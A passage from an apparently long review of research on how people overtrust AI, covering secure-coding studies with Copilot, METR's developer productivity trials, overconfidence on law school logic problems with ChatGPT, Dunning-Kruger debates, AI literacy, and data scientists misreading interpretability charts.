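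Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, helped developers get their code to work. In the Gmail task, 91% of developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 45% of those without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the 44 developers wrote a fully secure program for either task, with or without Copilot.

All 44 developers left out the same security check in the connection task. When a program connects to a secure server, the server presents a certificate to identify itself. The program needs to check that the certificate is genuine and that the name on it matches the server it meant to reach. The Java library they used does the first check by default, but programmers have to add the second, which is the one the developers missed. An attacker with a genuine certificate for a gardening website could therefore intercept a connection meant for a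 bank, present the gardening certificate and read whatever the program sent.

Ordinary testing would not reveal this, because the program connects to the right server and works as long as nobody is attacking it. Reading the code helps little unless the reader already knows that the check should be there. As with the missing test result in the Qazi trial, the person has to notice that something is absent.

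Even so, across the two tasks, the developers agreed that they had solved the problem securely in about 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and about 31 of 44 without it. They disagreed, and so recognised that their code was insecure, in three cases with Copilot and eight without. That difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that Copilot made developers less aware of flaws. They were similarly overconfident about code they had written themselves, so the study does not show that AI caused their overconfidence.

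Copilot also had no significant effect on how many security mistakes the developers made. This is partly a floor effect, as in the skin disease study, because nobody wrote fully secure code without AI either. Most individual flaws were also either nearly universal or very rare in both conditions, which left little room for a difference. Because no one seems to have had a fully secure solution of their own, we can't tell how many developers would have given one up for an insecure one from Copilot.

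Earlier experiments found mixed effects of AI on security. Mousavi and colleagues describe one with 58 students in which Codex raised the rate of serious security mistakes by less than 10%, and another with 25 students and professionals in which Copilot improved security, but only on the harder problem. Together with Perry and colleagues' result, these findings suggest that the effect depends on the task and on how well people would have done without AI.

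### Asking for secure code

Copilot could have fixed some of the flaws if the developers had asked it to. Only seven of the 44 mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had just copied the wording of the task. The other two raised it deliberately, and both had rated their familiarity with the relevant security methods as high or very high.

One developer asked Copilot to review finished code for security. It suggested improvements, including safer storage for login details, but the developer made none of them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted any certificate, genuine or not, with a note that this part needed replacing before real use. When the developer asked it to check again, Copilot corrected the mistake.

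The researchers then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 developers' saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 programs that allowed outdated and unsafe versions of the connection protocol. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases and recommended it in 45% of the rest, so about a third of the programs got neither. In the Gmail task, it missed several flaws completely. Asking for a review is therefore worthwhile, but programmers who rely on it need to know enough to notice what it missed.

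The developers were experts in programming but not necessarily in security. The researchers required at least a year of experience with Java but did not require security knowledge. Someone can write reliable business software for years without learning about the name check, because the software works without it. An experiment with security specialists might have quite different results.

### Experience and checking

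Other research compares programmers with different amounts of experience. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it and some had named the relevant kinds of attack.

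Reviewing the code could have made up for leaving security out of the first prompt, but only two developers caught a flaw that the task description hadn't mentioned. One saw that a program for editing user profiles took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack that the developer admitted not having thought of.

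The developer who spotted the profile flaw had less experience than some who missed critical flaws. Bappy and colleagues grouped participants by whether they started work before, during or after the spread of AI coding tools, and the two successful developers came from different groups. The researchers conclude that specific security knowledge and habits of checking matter more than years of work.

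That may be right, but two successes among 14 people are too few to establish it. Nobody in the study had more than five years of experience. In the mammography experiment, experience made a large difference only in the group with about a decade of it, so a study of developers with one to five years could easily miss a similar effect. The developers also had less reason to be careful than usual, and one said he would not have been satisfied with the same code at work.

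For *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 people with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. The three groups had similar opinions of the code. For example, all three tended to agree that AI-generated code can look correct but behave incorrectly when run.

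The groups differed more in how they said they dealt with AI mistakes. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI system to try again instead of finding the error themselves, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Almost everyone now knows that AI makes mistakes, so professional training may do more to help people look for them than to make people aware of them.

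When Fawzy and colleagues took people's habits into account, being a professional no longer predicted checking. People who spent more time each week programming without AI checked more often, whichever group they belonged to. Perhaps regular practice keeps their skills fresh, or perhaps careful people prefer to write some of their own code. The survey can't separate these explanations. It also relied on self-reports, and the developers Bappy and colleagues studied had described careful habits that they didn't always follow when coding.

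### Slower with AI but feeling faster

Even a programmer who catches every error can overtrust an AI system by using it for work that would go faster without it. Surveys usually find that programmers think AI saves time. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company, 42% of whom had more than 20 years of experience. Of the 57, 88% said AI had made them more productive, and 44 people put the gain at 25% or more. The survey did not measure how long their work took.

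*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial compared developers' beliefs about how long tasks take with the time they spent. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, and when they used AI, it was mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

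The developers predicted that having AI available would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This figure adjusts for the tasks with AI, which happened to be slightly harder. The raw difference was 34%. After the study, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes, and they thought it had taken 80.

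The developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They misjudged the effect of AI, which is much harder to observe because a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

Screen recordings showed that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI system's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem shorter, although the researchers found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

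Overreliance explains little of this result. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI system's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of its code. But reading and rejecting code takes time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and solved it without AI. Developers didn't have to use AI when it was available, so those who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Before seeing the AI's output, they overestimated how useful it would be, and reading the output carefully could not recover the lost time.

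The slowdown seemed greater on tasks the developers already knew how to do. This makes sense, because an expert who can fix a bug from memory has little to gain from a system that doesn't know the project's history and unwritten rules. Some developers understood this, and one thought AI could not beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised piece of code. As a group, they still overestimated the value of AI. The trial included no beginners, so it doesn't show whether experts misjudge the benefit of AI more or less than other people. General users who take a law school test with AI help also overestimate how well they have done.

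### What the machine-learning experts predicted

Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accurate predictions. On average, they predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 38%, which was further from the actual result than the developers' own forecast of 24%.

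A group of 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%. Economists generally know much less about how language models work, so this comparison suggests that AI expertise added almost nothing to the accuracy of the average forecast. Both groups may have relied on the same earlier experiments, which had found that AI made programming tasks 21% to 56% faster, mostly on artificial exercises that needed no knowledge of an existing project. The developers knew their own projects, which may be why they expected a smaller speedup.

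We shouldn't conclude that machine-learning experts are gullible about AI, because they had to predict the average result of an unusual trial, in which very experienced programmers worked on software they knew extremely well. Knowing how a model is trained doesn't help much in predicting how long a maintainer will spend tidying up its code. An expert could also understand a model's typical errors well and still misjudge how long they take to correct.

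### How quickly the result went out of date

The trial was small and its results apply to AI tools from early 2025. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents that can carry out a whole task by themselves. It involved 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
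| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these numbers alone don't prove that AI saved time. METR nevertheless thinks that by early 2026 developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year before, and that the experiment is likely to understate the benefit. (*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says that the estimate for the original developers hardly changed, but this contradicts METR's own figures.)

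The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI might have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers could do other work while an agent was running.

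If the returning developers still believed that AI saved them about 20% of their time, they may by then have been roughly right. That wouldn't mean their judgment had improved, because better tools could have made their old overestimate accurate. Someone who had learned from the first trial that AI slows experts down, and kept avoiding it, might have been relying on it too little within a year.

Developers may also be right about their own speed but overlook costs that fall on other people. *Vibe Coding* describes activity data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. The data don't come from a randomised experiment, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. They still show why programmers' estimates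 of how much faster they work can be misleading about the benefit to a whole team.

### Whether knowing about the bias helps

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including some of its own staff, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who have better reason than most people to know that programmers can overestimate the benefit of AI, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group the researchers examined.

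METR suggests four possible reasons. Its staff may know about the earlier overestimates and have corrected for them, making their answers more accurate. They may have corrected too much. They may do different kinds of work from the other respondents, or be less able to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation but says it has little evidence for it.

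Another possible explanation is who chose to respond. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email replied, while METR's staff and their acquaintances responded at a much higher rate. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer an email about AI, the other groups would contain more of them, and METR's staff could look cautious only because they were more typical.

The survey can't settle the matter because nobody knows the true benefit for any of the respondents. Some evidence suggests that the highest estimates were too high. Seven people gave answers of at least ten times on two or more of the questions about value. METR could find public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain, though this doesn't show that the lowest estimates were right.

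Knowing about a specific bias should, in principle, be more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because a measured bias has a direction and a size that people can adjust for. In METR's first trial, tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed (1.19 ÷ 0.80). Someone who feels that AI halves their working time could apply the same correction:

corrected time = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

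That person would conclude that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, not twice as fast. But the correction works only if the bias has stayed the same. If tasks now take just 1.1 times as long as people believe, the person's tasks take 55% of the time they would without AI. That makes the person about 1.8 times as fast, and the old correction would miss much of the benefit. METR's staff could therefore know the bias of early 2025 well and still misjudge their work in 2026. It is also unclear how much they should have adjusted their unusually low answers, because those answers concerned value and the first trial measured time.

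Researchers could test whether this knowledge helps by telling a random half of a group of developers about the 2025 result. All the developers would then do some tasks with AI and some without, and estimate how much time AI had saved them. If the informed half's estimates were closer to their measured results than the other half's were, the knowledge would have helped. If the informed half gave lower estimates whether or not AI had saved them time, the knowledge would have made them more pessimistic but no better calibrated.

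Specific knowledge is easier to use in security because a programmer can turn it into a check. Mousavi and colleagues told the developers in their study that security mattered, but this wasn't enough. The developers would have known what to look for if they had been reminded to compare the name on the certificate with the server's name. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment in which security prompts and guidelines made developers less likely to use insecure AI-generated code. Such reminders cover only the flaws that someone has thought to list, but a missing check remains a flaw until someone adds it, whereas an estimate of time saved can change.

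Programmers who want to know whether AI saves them time can copy METR's method on a small scale. They would list their tasks, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and record how long each takes. They would need many tasks, because completion times vary so much, and they would have to give up AI for about half of them. One developer in METR's second experiment completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

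## AI literacy and overestimated scores on a law school test

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people logic problems from an American law school admission test, let them use ChatGPT and asked how many they thought they had solved. Most people overestimated their scores, and those who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more.

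Researchers at Aalto University in Finland led the study, and the journal version is called *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the evidence for that claim is weaker than his wording suggests.

### Twenty problems with ChatGPT

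In the first study, 246 people solved 20 multiple-choice problems that required no legal knowledge. A ChatGPT window running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated their total score. The second study had 452 participants, of whom 245 used ChatGPT and 207 worked without AI. The researchers promised them a bonus for accurate estimates.

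| | People | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT clearly helped. In an earlier study, 3,543 people tried the same problems without AI and scored 9.5 on average, about 3.5 points less than the first group, which used ChatGPT. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the people it helped did slightly worse than they would have by copying all its answers. Nobody in the first group scored more than 16, but on average they claimed to have solved more than 16 problems.

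The last row of the table casts doubt on Aalto University's headline, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. The first study had suggested that ChatGPT made overestimation worse, but it compared its participants with the earlier sample, not with a control group of its own. People also don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, average predictions for a final test were too low in every group, with no significant difference between groups with and without AI.

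The two groups in the second study may have overestimated for different reasons. After the test, people in the first study guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17.7 of the 20 problems, roughly four more than it did. (Some guesses must have been above 20, but the average was similar in the subgroups that appear to have none.) About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. People who copy answers from a system they expect to score 17 or 18 will expect a similar score themselves, which reflects overtrust in the AI system more than an inflated view of their own reasoning.

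*Explaining Too Much?*, a later experiment with 559 people and similar problems, found that showing a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer raised people's trust but did not improve their scores.

GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models, and with a current one an estimate of 17 might be about right.

### The size of the link with AI literacy

Everyone who used ChatGPT also filled in SNAIL, a questionnaire designed for people who are not AI experts. They used its 31 items to rate their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. The table shows how each part correlated with the results in the first and second studies. With samples of this size, a correlation between about −0.13 and 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

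| Self-rated AI literacy | Overestimate of score | Average confidence | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 and 0.20 | 0.13 and 0.21 | −0.06 and −0.04 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 and 0.14 | 0.25 and 0.14 | 0.06 and 0.08 |
| Practical application | 0.05 and 0.09 | 0.24 and 0.22 | 0.06 and 0.12 |

Only technical understanding correlated with overestimation in both studies, and the relationship was small: a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. Overestimates in the first study had a standard deviation of roughly 3.8 points, so someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate by about 4.3 points, and someone one standard deviation below average by about 2.7. Even people who claimed little technical knowledge were therefore overconfident on average.

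The correlation also doesn't show that knowledge caused the overconfidence. SNAIL measures perceived knowledge, and people who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may also be generous when they estimate their test scores. Chung and colleagues' survey about ChatGPT likewise linked a sense of superiority to perceived knowledge but not to tested knowledge. Participants in the Aalto studies filled in SNAIL after the test, so some may have rated their knowledge of AI more highly because they thought they had just used AI well.

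The researchers did not give SNAIL to the group without AI, so we can't tell whether people who claim technical knowledge are overconfident about working with AI in particular or about logic problems in general.

Overall, participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. For a right and a wrong answer from the same person, confidence would have been higher in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second study, confidence tended to be an even poorer guide for people who claimed more technical understanding (a correlation of −0.21), so they would have had less warning of which answers to check. The first study found a weaker link in the same direction (−0.10), which could be chance.

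### Overestimating a score is not overreliance

Suppose two people copy all of ChatGPT's answers, and 14 of the 20 are right. One thinks she scored 14 and the other thinks he scored 18. Both accepted six wrong answers, but only he overestimates his score. People can also overestimate their scores without accepting any AI output, as the people without AI did.

People who claimed technical knowledge scored about as well as everyone else, so their scores don't suggest that they relied on ChatGPT less wisely. But groups with equal scores can still overrely on it at different rates. The researchers don't report how often each person submitted a wrong answer that ChatGPT had given, though it should be possible to count this from the conversations they saved.

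In *Knowing About Knowing*, which also used logic problems, people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on AI advice. Overconfidence may lead to underreliance when people overrate their own reasoning and see little reason to take advice, but to overreliance when they overrate the AI system and see little reason to check it.

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) measured reliance more directly and found that participants followed incorrect machine-learning recommendations even when they could usually do the task without help, had information indicating very low confidence in the system's output, and had the expertise to understand that information. They did reject incorrect recommendations more often than correct ones.

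### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who are worst at a task overestimate themselves the most. David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported it in 1999 after testing students on humour, logic and grammar. According to an interview with Dunning on the University of Michigan website, students in the bottom quarter on some of the tests placed themselves at around the 60th percentile on average, when they were at around the 10th. Those in the top quarter often underestimated their rank, though by less. Dunning and Kruger argued that judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing one, so people who cannot solve a logic problem also cannot see that their solution is wrong.

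Fernandes and colleagues say that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. This is surprising at first sight, because the 110 lowest scorers in the first study overestimated by 4.5 points on average and the 22 highest scorers by only 1.7. But such a gap can arise even if weaker people are no worse at judging themselves, since someone with 16 points out of 20 can overestimate by four at most. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to separate a bias that everyone shares from poor self-knowledge among the less skilled. In simplified form:

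actual share correct = Φ(*θ*)

estimated share correct = Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)

Here *θ* is a person's skill, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a share between 0 and 1. A positive *b* raises everyone's estimates. A *σ* above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale, so weak performers overestimate more and strong ones may underestimate. The Dunning-Kruger effect requires both a positive *b* and *σ* above 1.

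The table applies the formula to two hypothetical people, one with enough skill to score 8 out of 20 and one with enough to score 16.

| | *b* | *σ* | Estimate by the person who scores 8 | Estimate by the person who scores 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sample, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| First study, with ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 | 11.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, weaker test-takers overestimate their scores and stronger ones underestimate theirs, but with ChatGPT both overestimate. In the second study, *σ* was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The interval for the figure with AI is 0.93 to 1.36, so the effect may have shrunk rather than vanished.

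ChatGPT may have removed the effect by removing most of the differences in performance. More than half of the people in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16. Someone who copies ChatGPT's answers gets roughly ChatGPT's score, regardless of their skill at logic. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how they were doing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) similarly argues that AI separates people's performance from their knowledge of it, rather than making the Dunning-Kruger pattern steeper.

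Aalto University describes the link with AI literacy as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect. That is misleading, because the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns skill at the task, and self-rated AI literacy was almost unrelated to people's scores. Dunning mentions in the interview that one group found AI made the best performers more overconfident than the worst. If he means the Aalto studies, their raw scores show the opposite.

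### Whether the original effect was partly luck

Luck may explain much of the classic pattern. Suppose three people each have enough skill to score 12 on average, and each predicts a score of 12. One is unlucky and scores 9, another scores 12, and the third is lucky and scores 15. The lowest scorer then seems overconfident by three points and the highest scorer seems underconfident by three, although all three judged their ability correctly.

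Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, offer a different account of overconfidence. They reanalyze the Dunning-Kruger effect to try to remove the distortion caused by sorting people by their test scores, which are partly random. They explain the method in an article for general readers, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026). Researchers can instead sort people by the scores they expected, but these guesses are partly random too. If three people all score 12 but guess 9, 12 and 15, sorting by guesses makes the person who guessed 15 look overconfident. Dawson and de Meza therefore built on this approach to treat the randomness in scores and guesses equally.

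They applied the method to a replication with several thousand participants. People with high expectations did better on the test but were also more overconfident. The University of Bath, where Dawson works, goes further and says that the most able people tend to be the most overconfident. It also accepts that poor performers may sometimes be unable to recognise their own incompetence.

Dunning still defends the effect, and Fernandes and colleagues found the classic pattern among people not using AI, even with a model that also allows for luck. But their model gives everyone in a group the same bias. People of equal skill can differ a lot in confidence, so this simplification may have affected the result.

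If Dawson and de Meza are right, we should not expect experts to be modest about their abilities. Their confidence could still be some evidence of skill, since people who expected to do well did do better. An overconfident expert may catch more errors than a well-calibrated novice. However, the reanalysis covered tests taken without AI, so it doesn't show what happens when AI supplies much of the skill.

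### People who know less about AI want to use it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. Across seven studies, they mostly found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Between 64% and 74% of respondents in four polls expected the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

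In one study, 234 American students took a 25-question test on AI and answered 17 questions correctly on average. They then rated how they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work as written). Every ten additional correct answers was associated with a rating about half a point lower. About 42% of the students failed an attention check, but the result held when they were excluded. In another study, of 401 adults, those with lower test scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. This relationship hardly changed after the researchers accounted for general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology.

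Tully and colleagues argue that people who understand AI less are more drawn to using it because it seems more magical to them. When a chatbot writes a love poem, someone with little knowledge of AI may be awed that a machine appears to have feelings, while someone who knows about training data and pattern matching is less impressed. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable than more literate people did and feared its effects more, so their interest in using it did not come from thinking it worked better.

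The link depends on the task. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer AI or a human to do various tasks. People with lower AI literacy were more willing to choose AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while people with higher literacy were more willing to choose it for other tasks. Tully and colleagues give logic as an example of a quality that people don't see as distinctly human, so more literate people might be keener to use AI on a test like the one in the Aalto studies.

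The two teams' findings are compatible. People who score well on a test of AI knowledge may use AI less for poems and essays, while people who rate their own knowledge highly overestimate how well they did on logic problems they solved with ChatGPT. Neither finding shows who accepts more wrong answers.

The students' ratings come closest to measuring overreliance, because the top two points on the scale differed in whether the student would check the chatbot's facts before submitting its work. A preference for submitting unchecked work is a plausible warning sign. But the students only stated what they would do, and the average ratings also reflect whether they would use the chatbot at all.

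### Teaching people about AI

Experiments that randomly assign AI lessons give better evidence about cause. The hope, as described in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), is that AI literacy shifts people's use of AI towards checking and critical evaluation rather than reducing it. The results so far are mixed.

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested short tutorials on people who then made decisions with advice from a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced overreliance on it in cases unlike its training data, but only among people who were already good at the task. No tutorial changed how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model. This may be because a tutorial can teach people when to be suspicious but cannot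 give them a better answer. AI literacy may therefore work best as an addition to domain expertise.

Practice at finding errors can also make people more cautious without improving their judgment. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested an exercise in which people looked for faults in an AI system before using its advice. They then relied on the system less but were no better at judging when to rely on it, perhaps because they had seen its weaknesses early on. Like distrustful experts who reject good and bad advice alike, they may have benefited less from its correct answers.

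*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some participants played a language model going through training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group rated theirs (55.2 compared with 51.4, a little over half a standard deviation). But trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. Both groups had learned about AI's limitations, which could explain the shared fall. The role-play group's knowledge of how models learn seems to have added little to the fall.

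Lower trust would not show that people had become better at rejecting wrong answers. Chen and Chiu's short courses had a similar limitation, and the trials with AI-trained physicians had no untrained group. An experiment on the general public could avoid both problems by randomly assigning who gets the lesson and counting how many right and wrong chatbot answers people accept.

Regular use of AI may teach some skills, such as recognizing AI-written text, better than a short lesson does. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether 300 articles came from humans or AI. The majority vote of five untrained frequent users was wrong for only one article. Chen and Chiu's participants did little better than guessing, but they read short messages chosen to be hard to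 identify and were scored individually rather than by majority vote.

Frequent users probably learn to recognise AI writing because they see so much of it and know where it came from. They get much less practice at recognising false statements, because a chatbot's wrong answers usually have the same style as its right ones, and users often never find out which were wrong.

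## AI specialists who trusted AI output too much

Even after a course on AI, most people know far less about how AI systems fail than the specialists who build or study them. Specialists can also be wrong about AI, like the machine-learning experts who overestimated how much it would speed up programmers. But those experts were making a forecast, not judging AI output in front of them. Two experiments and several public incidents come closer to testing how well specialists judge such output.

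### Data scientists who misread charts

Data scientists use interpretability tools to see what a model's predictions depend on. A chart from one of these tools might show that education raises a person's predicted income more than age does. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether such charts help data scientists notice that something is wrong.

Researchers gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994. They had built faults into the model's training data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. As a result, the model learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to earn a lot. Each participant used one of two tools and answered questions that touched on six problems.

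| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty mistakes are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed the first four problems, which were faults in the data, only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They did much better on the last two, perhaps because the questions pointed to them more directly. On average, they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

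One participant saw the jump at age 38, could not explain it, and decided it made sense. Another ran a statistical test that agreed with the chart and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test used the same faulty data, so it was not an independent check. Some participants trusted the tools partly because many other people use them. Two instead made little use of a tool whose explanations they found unclear.

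Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw manipulated charts, which showed the least important information as the most important and vice versa. These people were less confident in the model than those who saw the real charts, but not significantly less confident in the charts, even though the manipulation had changed only the charts. It also did not significantly affect how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of the three kinds of chart, and about half misunderstood them completely.

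Experience seemed to help. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, although the correlation was small (−0.27). Every model in the study had built-in faults, so this caution was appropriate. But the study had no sound model for comparison, so we can't tell whether experienced people were better at recognising a bad model or just more sceptical of models in general.

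The study also included no one without technical training, and members of the public misread such charts too. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model's credit decisions. The participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it did not cover, they often made up an answer without realising it. Data scientists may therefore misread charts often, but still less often than other people do.

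### Faith in unexplained numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and relying on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched three robots make identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing.

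The robots differed only in how they explained themselves. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each possible action was. This third robot took the action with the highest number, but nobody told the participants this.

The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. Some wrote that the numbers showed it was using mathematics, even though they did not know what the mathematics meant. Others thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot. This belief was partly reasonable, because the students had recently studied the method that produces such numbers, and a few guessed what they were. But they could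 not have learned from the numbers why the robot chose one action over another.

Some of the online workers were impressed for a different reason. They could not understand the numbers and took that as a sign of higher intelligence.

Across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice the online workers' odds. The groups differed most on how understandable the robot was, and the students' training gave them some reason to disagree with the workers on that quality. For intelligence, the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that AI training did not prevent faith in numbers, but it is weaker evidence that training increased it.

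Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, so even someone who thought them equally intelligent had to put one first. The study did not measure overreliance, because nobody accepted or rejected any advice. The students were only beginning to specialise in AI, so professionals might have been more sceptical.

### Later comparisons

Few later studies have tested specialists. Ziadeh and Knoche note that the vast majority of studies of AI explanations recruit non-experts. In one exception, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), 10 novices and 10 machine-learning experts used three kinds of explanation. The experts were more critical of the explanations and trusted the system less, but the groups were tiny and the difference in their ratings of the explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

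In an experiment reported in *When AI Persuades* (2026), people with expert-level familiarity with AI trusted deliberately misleading explanations less than people with little familiarity did. They also trusted ordinary explanations less, so at least part of their resistance may have been general distrust.

Understanding a particular chart may protect people from overtrust more than a career in AI does. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports experiments in which non-experts noticed more bias in biased models, and trusted them less, when charts of the models were redesigned to be easier to understand. Kaur and colleagues similarly found that people who accurately read the charts in their study were less willing to use the faulty model.

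Specialists sometimes use a tool well without fully understanding it. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten machine-learning practitioners studied successfully used an interpretability tool to answer questions, but they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was to begin with.

*DECODE* (2026) describes a tool that groups AI-generated explanations of the features a model has learned. When a feature was ambiguous, agreement among the explanations led interpretability experts to change their first hypotheses. The researchers warn that experts who see this agreement before forming their own view may become anchored to it. However, nobody knew the correct interpretations, so the experts may have been right to change their minds.

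### An expert on misinformation

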